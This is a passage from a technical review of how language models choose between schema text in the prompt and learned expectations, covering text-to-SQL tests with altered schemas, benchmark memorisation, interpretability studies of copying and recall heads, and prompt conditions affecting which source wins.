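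Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by fine-tuning Code Llama again with irrelevant tables in the training prompts. They scored its choice of tables on a scale from 0 to 100 that penalises both missing and unnecessary tables. The score rose from 57.9 to 88.0 on the schemas with added tables, but fell by about 2 to 5 points on the other schemas. When they instead trained Code Llama on every kind of changed schema, its execution accuracy with added tables rose from 40% to 58%, roughly its level on the original schemas.

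GPT-4's execution accuracy stayed between 45% and 48% on everything except merged columns. The researchers suggest that its broader training included more varied schemas. A wrong query sometimes returns the right result by chance, so they also had people judge samples of up to 200 queries for each type of schema change. These judges marked 62% of GPT-4's queries correct on the original schemas, 57% with renamed columns, and 55% to 57% with added, split or merged tables. Differences of about five points could easily be chance in samples of this size. The largest drop, to 46%, was on split columns, for which there were few questions.

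Zhang and colleagues also removed columns needed for the answer, so no correct query was possible. After training on such cases, Code Llama gave the expected refusal about 84% of the time. In most of the remaining cases it wrote a query anyway. The training also made it refuse nearly 8% of the original questions, which were all answerable.

### The same data in ten schemas

Tests on altered public benchmarks don't show how newer models behave on databases they have never seen. Kanchinadam, Menachery and Deshpande (2026), in *Same Data, Different Schemas*, generated data for a social media service and a retailer. For each, they used an entity-relationship model, which describes the things in a database and how they relate, to derive ten schemas that hold the same facts. One schema might keep all accounts in a single table with a column for the account type, while another has separate tables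 for streamers and subscribers.

Four models answered 15 questions about each business on every schema. Each prompt contained the full schema and one question, and the model had to reply with only a query. Because the facts were the same across schemas, the answers should have been too. The researchers calculated how often the results from each pair of schemas agreed.

| Model family | Social media | Retail |
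|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| Claude | 67.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT | 43.6% | 69.3% |
| DeepSeek | 33.9% | 47.4% |

The social media test used Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, among others. The retail test had more precise questions and used some newer models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Either difference could help explain its higher agreement.

Agreement is a stricter measure than accuracy. Ten schemas form 45 pairs, and one deviating answer affects nine of them, which lowers agreement on that question to 80%. If each answer is right with probability a, independently of the others, and no two wrong answers match, agreement is a², so Claude's 67.8% would correspond to an accuracy of about 82%. This is only an illustration, because the study has no reference answers and a model can give the same wrong answer for different schemas.

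Claude's results separate reading names from reading structure. In the social media test, all 150 of its queries, across ten unfamiliar schemas, were valid. PostgreSQL rejects any query that refers to an unknown table or column, so Claude used only existing names. But its answers differed for about a third of the pairs. The other three models all wrote some invalid queries, GPT the most, although faulty syntax was among the causes.

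The mismatches that Kanchinadam and colleagues describe mostly involve real tables and columns. One schema kept live streams in the same table as other live content. When asked for the streamers who hosted the most streams, Gemini counted the other content too, and the top result was an empty host ID with 2,000 streams. Another schema stored all creators in a general accounts table and also had a separate table for only streamers, who are one kind of creator. A query about creators used the streamer table and returned 1,480 rows instead of 2,843.

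Some mismatches have causes other than misreading the schema. One question was how many clips came from each live stream. On one schema, Claude's query included streams without clips, with a count of zero, while on another it left them out. The question doesn't specify which the user wants. Some queries also failed because they searched for `clip` where the data contained `Clip`, and the prompt did not show the data.

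For the retail database, the researchers then added the entity-relationship model to the prompt, with an explanation of how each schema represented it. Disagreement fell to about 10% overall. The schema had already contained every table and column name, so the improvement suggests that models had trouble inferring what the tables stood for. Few databases come with such a description.

The task also affects how much of a schema a model reproduces. In *How well do LLMs comprehend and design relational database schemata?*, Chakrabarti, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked models to describe schemas in ordinary language and then rebuild the schemas from those descriptions. They scored the rebuilt links between tables from 0 to 1, counting a link only if both tables and the linking columns were correct. When they explicitly asked for complete descriptions, GPT-5.4-mini's score on one collection rose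 from 0.228 to 0.909. A detail missing from a model's output is therefore weak evidence that the model failed to read it.

### Queries from memory

Results on public benchmarks can also mislead because a model may have learned the reference queries in training. Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026) checked this for Claude Opus 5.5 in *LuthorSQL*. Their system answers easy questions with a small local model and sends the rest to an agent that runs Opus. They asked Opus to write a query from only a question and the database name, with no schema or tools.

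The table compares these results with those of the agent, which could inspect and query the database. KaggleDBQA and Spider-Realistic are two other public benchmarks. A query counts as identical to the reference if the two match, ignoring spacing, capitalization and quotation marks.

| Questions from | Number | Correct without schema | Identical to reference | Correct with database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
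| Spider-Realistic | 508 | 94.7% | 92.3% | 92.7% |
| KaggleDBQA | 185 | 79.5% | 53.0% | 76.2% |
| BIRD, training data | 348 | 79.3% | 48.3% | 80.2% |
| BIRD, small development set | 500 | 86.2% | 58.4% | Not tested |

Opus did about as well without the schema as with the whole database. A reference query contains the right table and column names, so a model that has memorized the query can produce them without reading the schema. On the BIRD training questions, about 31% of the answers were correct but not identical to the reference. In those cases, Opus may have memorized part of the query or the schema, or guessed names that follow common conventions. This kind of memorization isn't universal, since GPT-4o-mini almost always failed on TPC-H without the schema.

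The researchers also tested whether Opus had memorized the questions themselves. They cut 100 questions from each benchmark in half and asked it to complete them. For the BIRD training data, Opus reproduced the missing half word for word in 77 cases when they named the benchmark and in 8 when they did not. The name would have helped little if Opus had only been guessing likely endings.

Memorisation makes it harder to interpret experiments that change the schema. If a model remembers the reference query for the original schema, that inflates its original score. Once the names change, the remembered query fails and the score drops, even if the model reads both schemas equally well. A model may also score well on an unchanged benchmark despite reading the schema poorly.

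Errors in the benchmark can help detect memorization, because a model that has memorized a wrong answer may repeat it. BIRD's maintainers revised their reference queries in 2025, and Memon and colleagues examined 83 development questions whose correct result had changed. Opus, which also saw suggestions from the small model, matched the old result 39 times and the new one 26 times. The small model alone matched the old result 15 times and the new one 24 times. Memorization would explain why Opus matched more old results than new ones, but with so few questions the difference could be chance.

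### Renamed and new databases

To test whether Opus depended on this memory, Memon and colleagues had DeepSeek V4.1 Flash rename every table and column in eight BIRD databases. A new name could not share any word of three or more letters with the old one. They also reworded the questions and hints, and confirmed that the rewritten reference queries still returned the original results.

On 177 questions, the Opus agent scored 72.9% with the new names and 72.3% with the old ones, a difference of one question. The small model had been unsure about these questions, so they were probably harder than average. Opus had remembered many of the original queries, yet it did no worse when the new names made those queries useless. This is good evidence that a strong agent can work from the names it is given.

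This result is weaker evidence about whether models misread a schema in the prompt. The agent had a tool that printed the schema, sample rows and column descriptions, and its instructions allowed up to eight queries per question. If it used a wrong name, it could see the error message and try again. It also received suggested queries from the small model, already rewritten with the new names. The result therefore covers only the agent's final answers, and we can't tell from it how often the first attempt contained an old name. Memon and colleagues add that renaming does not stop a model from remembering the structure of a query. With 177 questions, a drop of a few points could also go unnoticed.

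The researchers also built eight databases from public data on subjects such as earthquakes, product recalls and World Cup matches. The data was dated July 2026 or later, after the training cutoff of Opus 5.5, so the model could not have memorised the queries. The agent answered 97.4% of 227 questions correctly. In a separate run through Anthropic's programming interface, with the schema in the first message, Opus scored 95.6%, getting ten wrong. Even if all ten errors came from misreading the schema, that would be less than 5% of the questions. As before, Opus could run queries and correct itself.

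These questions were easier than BIRD's. A language model wrote them, and they often mention columns or codes by name, which makes schema linking simple. Reviewing models also rejected 13 questions as faulty before the test. If those count as errors, the agent's score falls from 97.4% to 92.1%. Still, neither the new names nor the new databases caused the collapse in accuracy that one would expect if Opus relied mainly on memory.

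### What a drop after renaming would mean

Suppose a column named `SEX` is renamed `Gender` and a model's accuracy falls. The model may still write `SEX`, because its training or a remembered query makes that name likely. The question may also contain the word "sex", which matched the old column name exactly, so the model now has to recognise a synonym. If the new name is vaguer, such as `Code`, even a careful reader might pick the wrong column. Execution accuracy counts all these failures alike, although a learned expectation has overridden the schema only when the model falls back on the old name.

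An experiment can separate these causes by changing one thing at a time:

- **Learned expectation:** look for the old name in the wrong queries. If it appears nowhere in the prompt, including the question, the model must have taken it from training.
- **Less informative names:** compare clear new names with meaningless ones, then add a glossary that explains the meaningless ones. If the glossary restores accuracy, the names had lacked information.
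- **Harder linking:** keep the new schema and reword the question to use its terms. If accuracy recovers, the problem was the match between the question and the schema.

The existing studies cover only parts of this question. Zhang and colleagues chose clear new names, which limits the loss of information, but they kept the questions fixed, so removing familiar names could also have made linking harder. The small drops they found are an upper limit on the average effect of learned names in that test only if the different sets of questions were equally difficult. Memon and colleagues changed the questions along with the names and removed the benefit of remembered queries. Accuracy did not fall, so none of these factors can have mattered much for their agent, unless they cancelled each other out. Kanchinadam and colleagues varied the structure, so their results mainly concern linking and query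 logic.

Code Llama chose tables much better after training on prompts that included irrelevant tables. The test schemas and questions stayed the same, so the improvement must have come from a change in the model's expectations, not from clearer names or easier questions. This experiment separates these causes most clearly, but no comparable experiment here isolates expectations about column names. None of the renaming tests used meaningless names either, so the good results for strong models may not carry over to databases full of unexplained codes.

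## What happens inside the network when the text and the expectation disagree?

Tests with renamed columns show which query a model writes, but not how the network arrives at it, which interpretability researchers study. When the context conflicts with what the model remembers, some components raise the score of the answer in the context, while others lower it or raise the score of the remembered answer. The model's output depends on the total of these effects.

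Nearly all of this research uses short factual prompts, such as a false statement about a capital city, and fairly small open models. The studies described here did not test column names or API signatures, so applying their results to tables and code is an inference.

### Two routes to the next token

Most language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token in the context as a vector, which is a list of numbers, and updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token's vector separately. A head gives every earlier token a weight and takes most of its information from the tokens with high weights. Researchers say the head "attends" to those tokens.

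Both parts of a layer add their output to the existing vector instead of replacing it. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, write the vector after layer l as

x_l = x_(l−1) + a_l + m_l

where a_l is the combined output of the attention heads and m_l is the output of the feed-forward layer. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a logit. A logit is a score that the model then converts into a probability.

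Because the outputs add up, researchers can multiply a single component's output by the same matrix to estimate which tokens it makes more likely. The estimate is rough, since later layers also process the output of earlier ones, and it can be misleading in the early layers.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. A model can reach the answer "London" by copying:

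1. At the final position, an attention head attends to "London", the word that completed the earlier statement about Poland's capital.
2. The head adds information about this word to the vector at the final position.
3. This addition raises the logit of "London".

Heads that continue a repeated pattern in this way are known as induction heads. The model can also reach "Warsaw" by recalling what it learned in training. Ortu and colleagues summarise earlier research on this route:

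1. Early feed-forward layers add facts associated with Poland, including its capital, to the vector at the word "Poland".
2. Later attention heads select the relevant fact and move it to the final position.
3. This addition raises the logit of "Warsaw".

Attention heads therefore take part in both routes, and some of them also store associations. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a head in GPT-2 small (2019) that can map a country's name to its capital. When the researchers gave the head only the name's initial vector, before any layer had processed it, the output still favoured some of the correct capitals. Another head in the same model passed the country's name along but did not contain this association.

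### An example with two column names

Suppose a table of penguin measurements has a column called `beak_len`, and the prompt lists it. Training has taught the model to expect `bill_length_mm`, the name in the well-known public dataset. If copying adds 5 to the logit of the real name and recall adds 4 to the logit of the expected one, and we ignore all other tokens, then

P(`beak_len`) = e^5 / (e^5 + e^4) ≈ 73%

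If copying adds only 3, the probability falls to about 27%. These numbers are made up for illustration. The probability depends only on the difference between the two logits. A lead of 1 gives the real name 73%, a lead of 2 gives it 88%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. If the software always picks the most likely token, even a tiny lead decides the result.

The real name can lose to the invented one in several ways. The copying heads may contribute 3 instead of 5, or they may contribute 5 while another head subtracts 2. Copying may also work normally while recall contributes 6 instead of 4. In each case, the real name has a probability of about 27%, so we can't tell from the output which happened.

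The additive picture is a simplification. Both names consist of several tokens, so the two routes compete only where the names diverge. One component can affect both names. Later components depend on the output of earlier ones, so weakening one head may change what another contributes.

### Changing individual heads

Researchers test whether a component affects the answer by changing its strength and running the model again. Yu and colleagues estimated how much each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B, an open model, favoured either the capital learned in training or the one in the prompt. They used 200 example prompts to choose one "memory head" and one "in-context head". They then changed the strength of these heads and tested the model on 62,992 combinations of a country and a wrong capital.

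Multiplying the memory head's output by −0.7 raised the share of answers that used the city in the prompt from 26% to 86%. A negative multiplier makes the head lower the logits of tokens that it would normally raise, which goes further than switching it off. So the experiment shows that this head can control the answer, but not how much it usually contributes. Strengthening the in-context head had a smaller effect.

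Ortu and colleagues used a wider range of facts, with prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small favoured the false answer in 96% of 10,000 prompts. About 70% of the attention heads' opposition to the false answer came from two heads. These heads attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, rather than attending to "iPhone" and raising the logit of "Apple".

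The researchers then made these two heads give five times as much weight to the false answer, which changed only 2 of the 33,264 attention weights in the network. They made a similar change to three heads in the larger Pythia-6.9B. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues later repeated the experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) and added Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model.

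| Study | Model | Change | Answers from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | Reverse one memory head | 43% → 4% |
| | | Strengthen the same head | 43% → 50% |
| Ortu and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Strengthen two heads | 4% → 50% |
| | Pythia-6.9B | Strengthen three heads | 30% → 50% |
| Dotsinski and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Switch off one copying head, or strengthen two heads that favour the true answer | 15% → 22% |

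The starting rates can't be compared between studies because the prompts and scoring differ. The effect on Llama was much smaller than on the two models that Ortu and colleagues tested. Llama may spread the computation over more attention heads, or the method may have missed the important ones. About half of the final logits for both answers appeared only in Llama's last layer, and the researchers could not explain why.

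### Heads that suppress copying

The heads that suppress false statements in the prompt also seem to suppress true ones. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this in GPT-2 small and Pythia-6.9B by replacing the false statement in each prompt with the true one and strengthening the same heads. Both models gave fewer correct answers, whereas strengthening heads that suppress only falsehoods should have done no harm. With a multiplier of 10, each model was right less than 70% of the time, and Pythia-6.9B often continued with a word such as "the" or "also" instead of the answer.

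These heads therefore seem to suppress copying in general, whether the copied statement is true or false. When the prompt contains a false statement, weakening the false answer makes the true one more likely.

Some of the apparent recall was also copying from another part of the prompt. In 62.3% of the prompts for GPT-2 small, the subject's name contained the true answer, as "Microsoft Office 2007" contains "Microsoft". With the heads strengthened tenfold, the model gave the true answer in 71% of these cases. When the name didn't contain the answer, it gave the true answer in only 23% of cases, and neither the true answer nor the false one in 45%. The difference was much smaller for Pythia-6.9B, which seems to recall more facts when the name doesn't contain them. On those prompts, strengthening the heads raised its share of true answers from about 30% to about 40%.

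Dotsinski and colleagues found another problem with the original data. Ortu and colleagues had meant to include only facts that the model could complete correctly when the prompt contained no false statement, but GPT-2 small's most likely completion was correct for only 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. For the other prompts, a failure to recall the fact might mean the model had never learned it. After removing these prompts, Dotsinski and colleagues still reproduced the main results for both models from the original study.

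They also reworded the prompt so that it no longer repeated the same sentence. For example, they followed the false statement about the iPhone with a question about which company had developed the phone. The share of answers that GPT-2 small gave from memory rose from 5% to 50% without any change to the network, which was about as large an effect as strengthening the heads. The comparison isn't exact because the two versions used different sets of facts, but it suggests that much of the copying came from continuing a repeated sentence.

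### Do fixed context heads and memory heads exist?

The terms "context head" and "memory head" suggest that each head has a permanent job, and there is some evidence for such heads. Yu and colleagues changed most of a model's answers about capitals by altering just one head. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson, 2026) describes how Jin and colleagues (2024) removed selected heads to make models rely more on either context or memory.

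But these roles often change with the subject matter. When Yu and colleagues applied the same changes to a dataset with many kinds of fact, the model gave fewer remembered answers, fewer copied answers and more answers that matched neither source. Their analysis of the memory head's weights showed that the head favours words about geography. It may therefore supply geographical knowledge and have no general role in choosing memory over context.

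Campregher and colleagues found attention heads in Pythia-6.9B whose effect reverses depending on the type of question. One favoured the answer in the prompt for questions about locations and the true answer for questions about languages. Its average effect over all the questions was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it. The two strongest suppressing heads in GPT-2 small, by contrast, favoured the true answer in every category, although by different amounts.

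*Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) challenges the idea of fixed roles more directly, reporting that a single component can carry both contextual information and remembered knowledge, which it calls "superposition". According to *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), the same work found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, and that the effects of changing several heads do not always add up. The second finding is a problem for the arithmetic in the column example, where each contribution stays the same when another changes. The method proposed in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* runs the model twice to reduce the effects of superposition.

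The findings are compatible if a head's role depends on the prompt. Jeripity Venkata (2026) takes a similar view in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, describing the distinction as one of dominant rather than exclusive function. There is good evidence that some heads have strong, repeatable effects on one type of question, but poor evidence that the same heads determine whether the model uses context or memory for every type. A memory head found with questions about capital cities is therefore unlikely to be a reliable guide to how a model chooses column names.

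### The role of feed-forward layers

Ortu and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, attention heads contributed more than feed-forward layers to the difference between the two answers. But their measurement may understate the importance of feed-forward layers. If a feed-forward layer adds a fact at the word "iPhone" and a head later moves it to the final position, the fact counts as the head's contribution when measured at the final position.

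*ReDeEP* (2024) gives feed-forward layers a larger role. It studied retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. It compared cases in which the model had learned the true answer with cases in which it hallucinated. In the hallucinated cases, the copying heads used the documents less accurately, and certain feed-forward layers added more information from training.

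Jeripity Venkata summarises these as two separate failures. Copying heads may lose information they attended to, or feed-forward layers may overwrite it with what the model learned in training. According to the same summary, experiments have confirmed both as causes. *ReDeEP* also proposes correcting this by strengthening the copying heads and weakening the feed-forward layers.

In the column example, a copying failure would lower the contribution to `beak_len` from 5 to 3, and overwriting would raise the contribution to `bill_length_mm` from 4 to 6. In both cases, the model could attend to the right column and still write the wrong name, so a high attention weight on that column doesn't prove that the model will use it.

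In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) studied much smaller parts of the network. A feed-forward layer consists of many neurons, each of which adds its own vector. The researchers focused on "entropy neurons", which change how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens but have little effect on the ranking of those tokens. In Phi-1.5, a model with about 1 billion parameters, they selected 12 entropy neurons in the last layer and replaced their activity with its average value. They compared the results with those from doing the same to 100 random groups of 12 other neurons.

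The neurons seem to restrain copying, but the effect was small. Of the answers that had matched neither the context nor the model's memory, 2.5% switched to the answer in the context, compared with 0.3% for the random groups. Of the answers that had come from memory, 0.4% switched, compared with 0.2%. Most of the evidence therefore comes from answers that had matched neither source, rather than from answers that had come from memory. The corresponding figures for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Llama 3 8B ranged from 2% to 6.2%.

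The models in this experiment always wrote the most likely token, so an answer could change only if a different token became the most likely. If the real column's lead fell from 1 to 0.5, for example, its probability would drop from 73% to 62%, but the model would still choose it. Tighidet and colleagues examined only the last layer and say that other neurons and components may also regulate copying.

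### A single direction for context or memory

Other researchers have looked for a general signal that controls which source the model uses, instead of the heads that carry each answer. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) describes such a signal in models trained on a task where they had to answer either from the context or from prior knowledge. A single direction in the space of the model's vectors represented this choice, and moving a vector along it made the model rely more on one source or the other.

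This worked in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. In Llama, it also carried over to other datasets, including one on arithmetic, and to versions of the model without the special training. Models that performed the task better tended to show a larger difference between the two instructions along this direction.

Heads can change roles even if there is a single control signal, since that signal could affect different heads for different questions. But the task specified which source to use, which requests for code rarely do. The experiment therefore shows that models can represent and follow an explicit choice of source, and is weaker evidence that the same signal settles a conflict when the prompt leaves the choice open.

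Farahani and colleagues looked for a similar signal without training the models further. They wrote pairs of sentences containing the same wrong answer. One sentence stated it as a fact about the subject of the question, and the other mentioned it in an unrelated context. For example, one sentence placed a ridge on the wrong continent, and the other named that continent in a remark about gardening.

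The researchers averaged the model's vectors for each kind of sentence and subtracted the average for relevant sentences from the average for irrelevant ones. The result, v, is a steering vector. Adding a multiple of it to the model's vector h at a chosen token gives

h′ = h + αv

A positive α should make the model treat the context as irrelevant and answer from memory, while a negative α should make it treat the context as relevant and copy the answer from it. The researchers tested both directions on Gemma2-2B, T5Gemma-2B and OLMo-2-1B.

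They conclude that copying is easier to induce than recall. Inducing copying took an α of only −3, had little effect on fluency, and worked whether they changed the vector at the subject, the wrong answer or the last token. Inducing recall took an α of 30 and made the text noticeably less fluent. It worked only at the wrong answer, where the change shifted the model's attention from that answer to the subject.

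Copying was easier to induce than recall, but it did not succeed more often. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the best recall setting for Gemma2-2B restored the true answer in 66% of cases, while the best copying setting produced the answer in the context in 34%. The rates for OLMo-2-1B were 25% and 15%. The recall and copying rates aren't directly comparable, because the recall test started with a confident false statement and the copying test with a vague mention of the wrong answer. Every model also had instructions to copy an answer from the context if it found one, which may have made copying easier to induce.

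Yu and colleagues also found it harder to increase recall than copying. Ortu and colleagues did increase recall by a large amount, but this does not contradict that finding, because they did it by strengthening heads that suppress copying. Farahani and colleagues also restored recall by weakening copying.

### When the choice becomes visible

Fouilhé and colleagues examined the competition layer by layer in 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. After every layer, they converted the vector at the final position into probabilities and compared the probability of the remembered capital with that of the capital in the prompt. In every model family, the two probabilities separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Similarly, the early layers of GPT-2 small contributed almost nothing to the difference between the two answers.

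The earlier layers can still matter even if the two answers separate late. Farahani and colleagues restored recall most successfully by changing vectors in the early layers, and changing the last token did not restore it at all. The early layers may influence which information reaches the final position long before either answer becomes visible there. Fouilhé and colleagues observed the competition without changing any components, so their results show when the difference appears but not what causes it.

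### From capital cities to column names

The same two routes probably affect column names, since a transformer uses the same components for code and prose. But a schema differs from the prompts in these experiments in ways that could change the result.

In most of the experiments, the context is false and the remembered answer is true, whereas a schema in the context is correct. Heads that suppress all copying could lower the logit of `beak_len` just as they lower the logit of "Google", which would make the error more likely. The real column name and the expected one also tend to have similar meanings, and Ortu and colleagues found that models gave the remembered answer more often when it was similar in meaning to the one in the prompt.

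Copying may also be weaker from a schema than from the factual prompts. Many of those prompts repeat almost the same sentence, which makes the copied answer easy to continue. A schema usually lists each column once, in a form quite different from the code that uses it. If the GPT-2 small result with reworded prompts carries over, a model should copy a column name more readily from earlier code that uses it than from a list of columns.

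A factual prompt usually contains one answer to copy, but a schema can contain hundreds of names, so the model first has to find the right one. If a copying head attends to the wrong column, the model outputs a real but incorrect name. This would be a failure of schema linking, and strengthening the head would not fix it.

Column names also tend to be longer than the answers Ortu and colleagues used, which all fit in a single token. A name such as `O_ORDERDATE` takes several. After writing `O.`, a model might choose `ORDER` instead of `O_`, which makes the rest of the expected name more likely. A small difference between the logits at one token can therefore decide the whole name.

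The choice of models also limits these findings. Several of the studies used base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The experiments require access to the network's internal vectors, so outside researchers can't repeat them on commercial models such as Claude Opus 5.5, which did well in the tests with renamed databases.

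## Which conditions decide whether the text or the expectation wins?

Researchers can still test commercial models from the outside, by writing prompts that contradict what the models learned and recording their answers. In many controlled tests, the models almost never ignore the contradiction, which suggests that learned expectations are not generally stronger than the context.

Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions from PopQA, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question followed a confident false statement, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. The questions fell into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. Four of the models gave the false answer at least 94% of the time in every group. Only Llama 4 Maverick resisted more, mainly on well-known subjects.

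Older studies disagree about how often this happens. According to Jeripity Venkata, Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their remembered answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues (2024) found that they followed the text about 96% of the time. The proposed explanation is that researchers have compared three different situations, or "regimes":

- **A single document:** the model sees only the document and the question, and the quality of the document matters most.
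- **Open competition:** the model has already given its own answer when it sees the document, and how well it knows the fact matters most.
- **An assigned source:** the instructions tell the model which source to use, and this matters more than anything else.

The table shows how often each model gave the false answer, as a percentage. "Obscure" and "famous" are the groups with the fewest and most page views. The last column comes from a separate test with 100 of the questions.

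| Model | Document only, obscure | Document only, famous | After own answer, obscure | After own answer, famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 72 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99 | 99 | 95 | 71 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 97 | 96 | 95 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97 | 94 | 64 | 43 | 71 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95 | 72 | 85 | 54 | 51 |

When instructed to use only the document, all five models gave the false answer almost every time. When instructed to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, they gave it between 6% and 71% of the time.

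Most models also resisted the document more after giving their own answer, especially on famous subjects. When a single prompt merely reported the model's earlier answer, Claude and GPT-5.5 still followed the document 94% and 98% of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to the conversation's structure. But the wording also differed, since only the two-step conversation included a statement that a new source disagreed.

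Without any document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so the false statement often replaced a wrong answer or a weak guess. That is easier than replacing something the model knows well. The questions also covered a narrow range of facts, and the false answer was always a single clear sentence.

### Familiarity, size and training

Fouilhé and colleagues also tested how familiarity and model size affect the outcome in their 31 open models. They paired 218 countries with false capitals to make 47,299 prompts, and added five other kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book. They estimated how often a model had seen a country in training from how often the country's name appears in ordinary text.

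In 17 of the 31 models, remembered answers were clearly more common for more frequent names. Qwen3-32B, the largest model, showed no such relationship. Models trained on very large amounts of text may have learned rare countries as firmly as common ones. Ordinary word frequency may also be a poor guide to what these models saw in training.

When the prompt contained a false statement, larger models gave the remembered answer more often, with a rank correlation of 0.53 between model size and how often they did so. This is partly because larger models have learned more facts. Without a false statement in the prompt, the smallest Pythia model tested recalled 13% of the facts and the largest recalled 53%. A small model that never learned a book's author can't answer from memory. But size also mattered for capital cities, which most models above about 1.4 billion parameters recalled well.

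Post-training, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, had no consistent effect. It reduced the use of remembered answers by 12.7 percentage points on average in the Qwen3 models but raised it by 20.9 points in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. The Reasoning versions of Ministral-3 used remembered answers 5 points less than the base models. A model trained to follow instructions therefore may not follow a schema more closely than its base model.

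Wording had the largest effect. Given the same false statement, Qwen3-14B's rate of remembered answers differed by 95 points between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". A rate measured with a single prompt may therefore reflect the prompt more than the model.

The amount and type of surrounding text matter too. Replacing the one-sentence false claim with a coherent passage of about 120 tokens made the false answer more likely in all 31 models. Unrelated text had mixed effects. With 128 tokens about plant cells between the claim and the question, Pythia-2.8B's rate of false answers rose from 29% to 93%, but the rate fell by almost 30 to 40 points in some Qwen3 and Ministral models. In programming, a long conversation often separates a schema from the code that uses it, and these results give no simple rule for how that distance affects the model's answers.

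### Copying, interpreting and plausibility

The effect of a contradiction also depends on what the model is asked to do with the text. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) first identified questions that each model answered consistently even when the questions were reworded. They then gave the model passages that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it implausibly. If a model answered that a boulder had carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the plausible contradiction gave Mars's gravity as the cause and the implausible one gave a dance party.

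When the task was to copy the sentence that answered the question, it made little difference whether the passage contradicted the model's expectations. When models had to interpret the passage and choose from four answers, all six did worse if the passage contradicted their expectations, even though they had been told to use only the passage. GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower with implausible passages than with passages that matched its expectations.

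Plausibility had a different effect when the task was to ignore the passage and answer from memory. A plausible false passage distracted GPT-5.2 much more than an implausible one. The model was right 33.7% of the time with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an implausible one, compared with 89.2% with an agreeing passage.

Differences in test design could explain why Sun and colleagues found a 31-point drop, while Jeripity Venkata found that GPT-5.5 almost always follows a document when told to use nothing else. Jeripity Venkata stated the false answer in nearly the same words as the question, so the model could copy it. Sun and colleagues required interpretation, chose questions on which the model had a stable view, and asked for an explanation before the answer. Any of these differences could have given the learned expectation more influence.

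Writing a column name involves both kinds of task. The model has to interpret the question to choose a column, then copy the name exactly. If the results carry over, a learned expectation should harm the choice more than the copying. This fits the text-to-SQL experiments, in which strong models mostly used real names but sometimes chose the wrong table.

### Corrections that leave the old version in place

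A competing name can also come from earlier in the same conversation. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, wrote 200 short texts in which one sentence corrects another. One text puts a meeting on Thursday, then corrects the day to Monday. In the control version, the first sentence puts a dinner on Thursday, so the word "Thursday" still appears but is never given as the day of the meeting.

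In eight of nine open models, the old value remained more likely than in the control, by 0.6 to 2.3 nats (the same unit as the logit differences in the earlier column example). An effect of this size doesn't necessarily change the answer. If "Monday" leads "Thursday" by 4 nats in the control, an effect of 2.3 nats would lower the probability of "Monday" only from about 98% to about 85%.

Ding also blocked attention to different parts of the text. In six models, the old value affected the answer through words that came after it, including the correction. In the other three, the answer drew at least partly on the original statement. Both are possible because a correction doesn't delete the earlier text. Ding concludes that adding a correction is less effective than removing the old version.

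The same should apply when a user pastes a schema and later mentions that someone renamed a column. Old code in the conversation might have an even stronger effect, because it shows the old name in use. The experiment used only simple template sentences and models with up to 70 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in current coding assistants.

### Code that contradicts habit

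A program can change what a familiar name means. In Python, the line `len, print = print, len` swaps two built-in functions, so `print` returns the length of something and `len` displays it. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, took 1,000 functions from public Python projects and added such a swap before each. They then compared the probabilities models gave to the original code, which was now wrong, and to a version adjusted for the swap.

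Every model preferred the original code every time. In the OPT and GPT-3 families, larger models generally preferred it more strongly, while models trained specifically for code showed no clear trend. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) classifies this as a "strong prior" failure, in which a very common meaning overrides a new one given in the prompt. Because the original functions were public, some models may also have memorised them. If so, the test measured memory of particular programs as well as habits about `len` and `print`.

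The researchers also showed chat models both versions and asked which was correct. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose correctly less than 4% of the time, and two early Claude models 10% to 18%. Random guessing would give about 50%, so the models consistently chose the familiar code.

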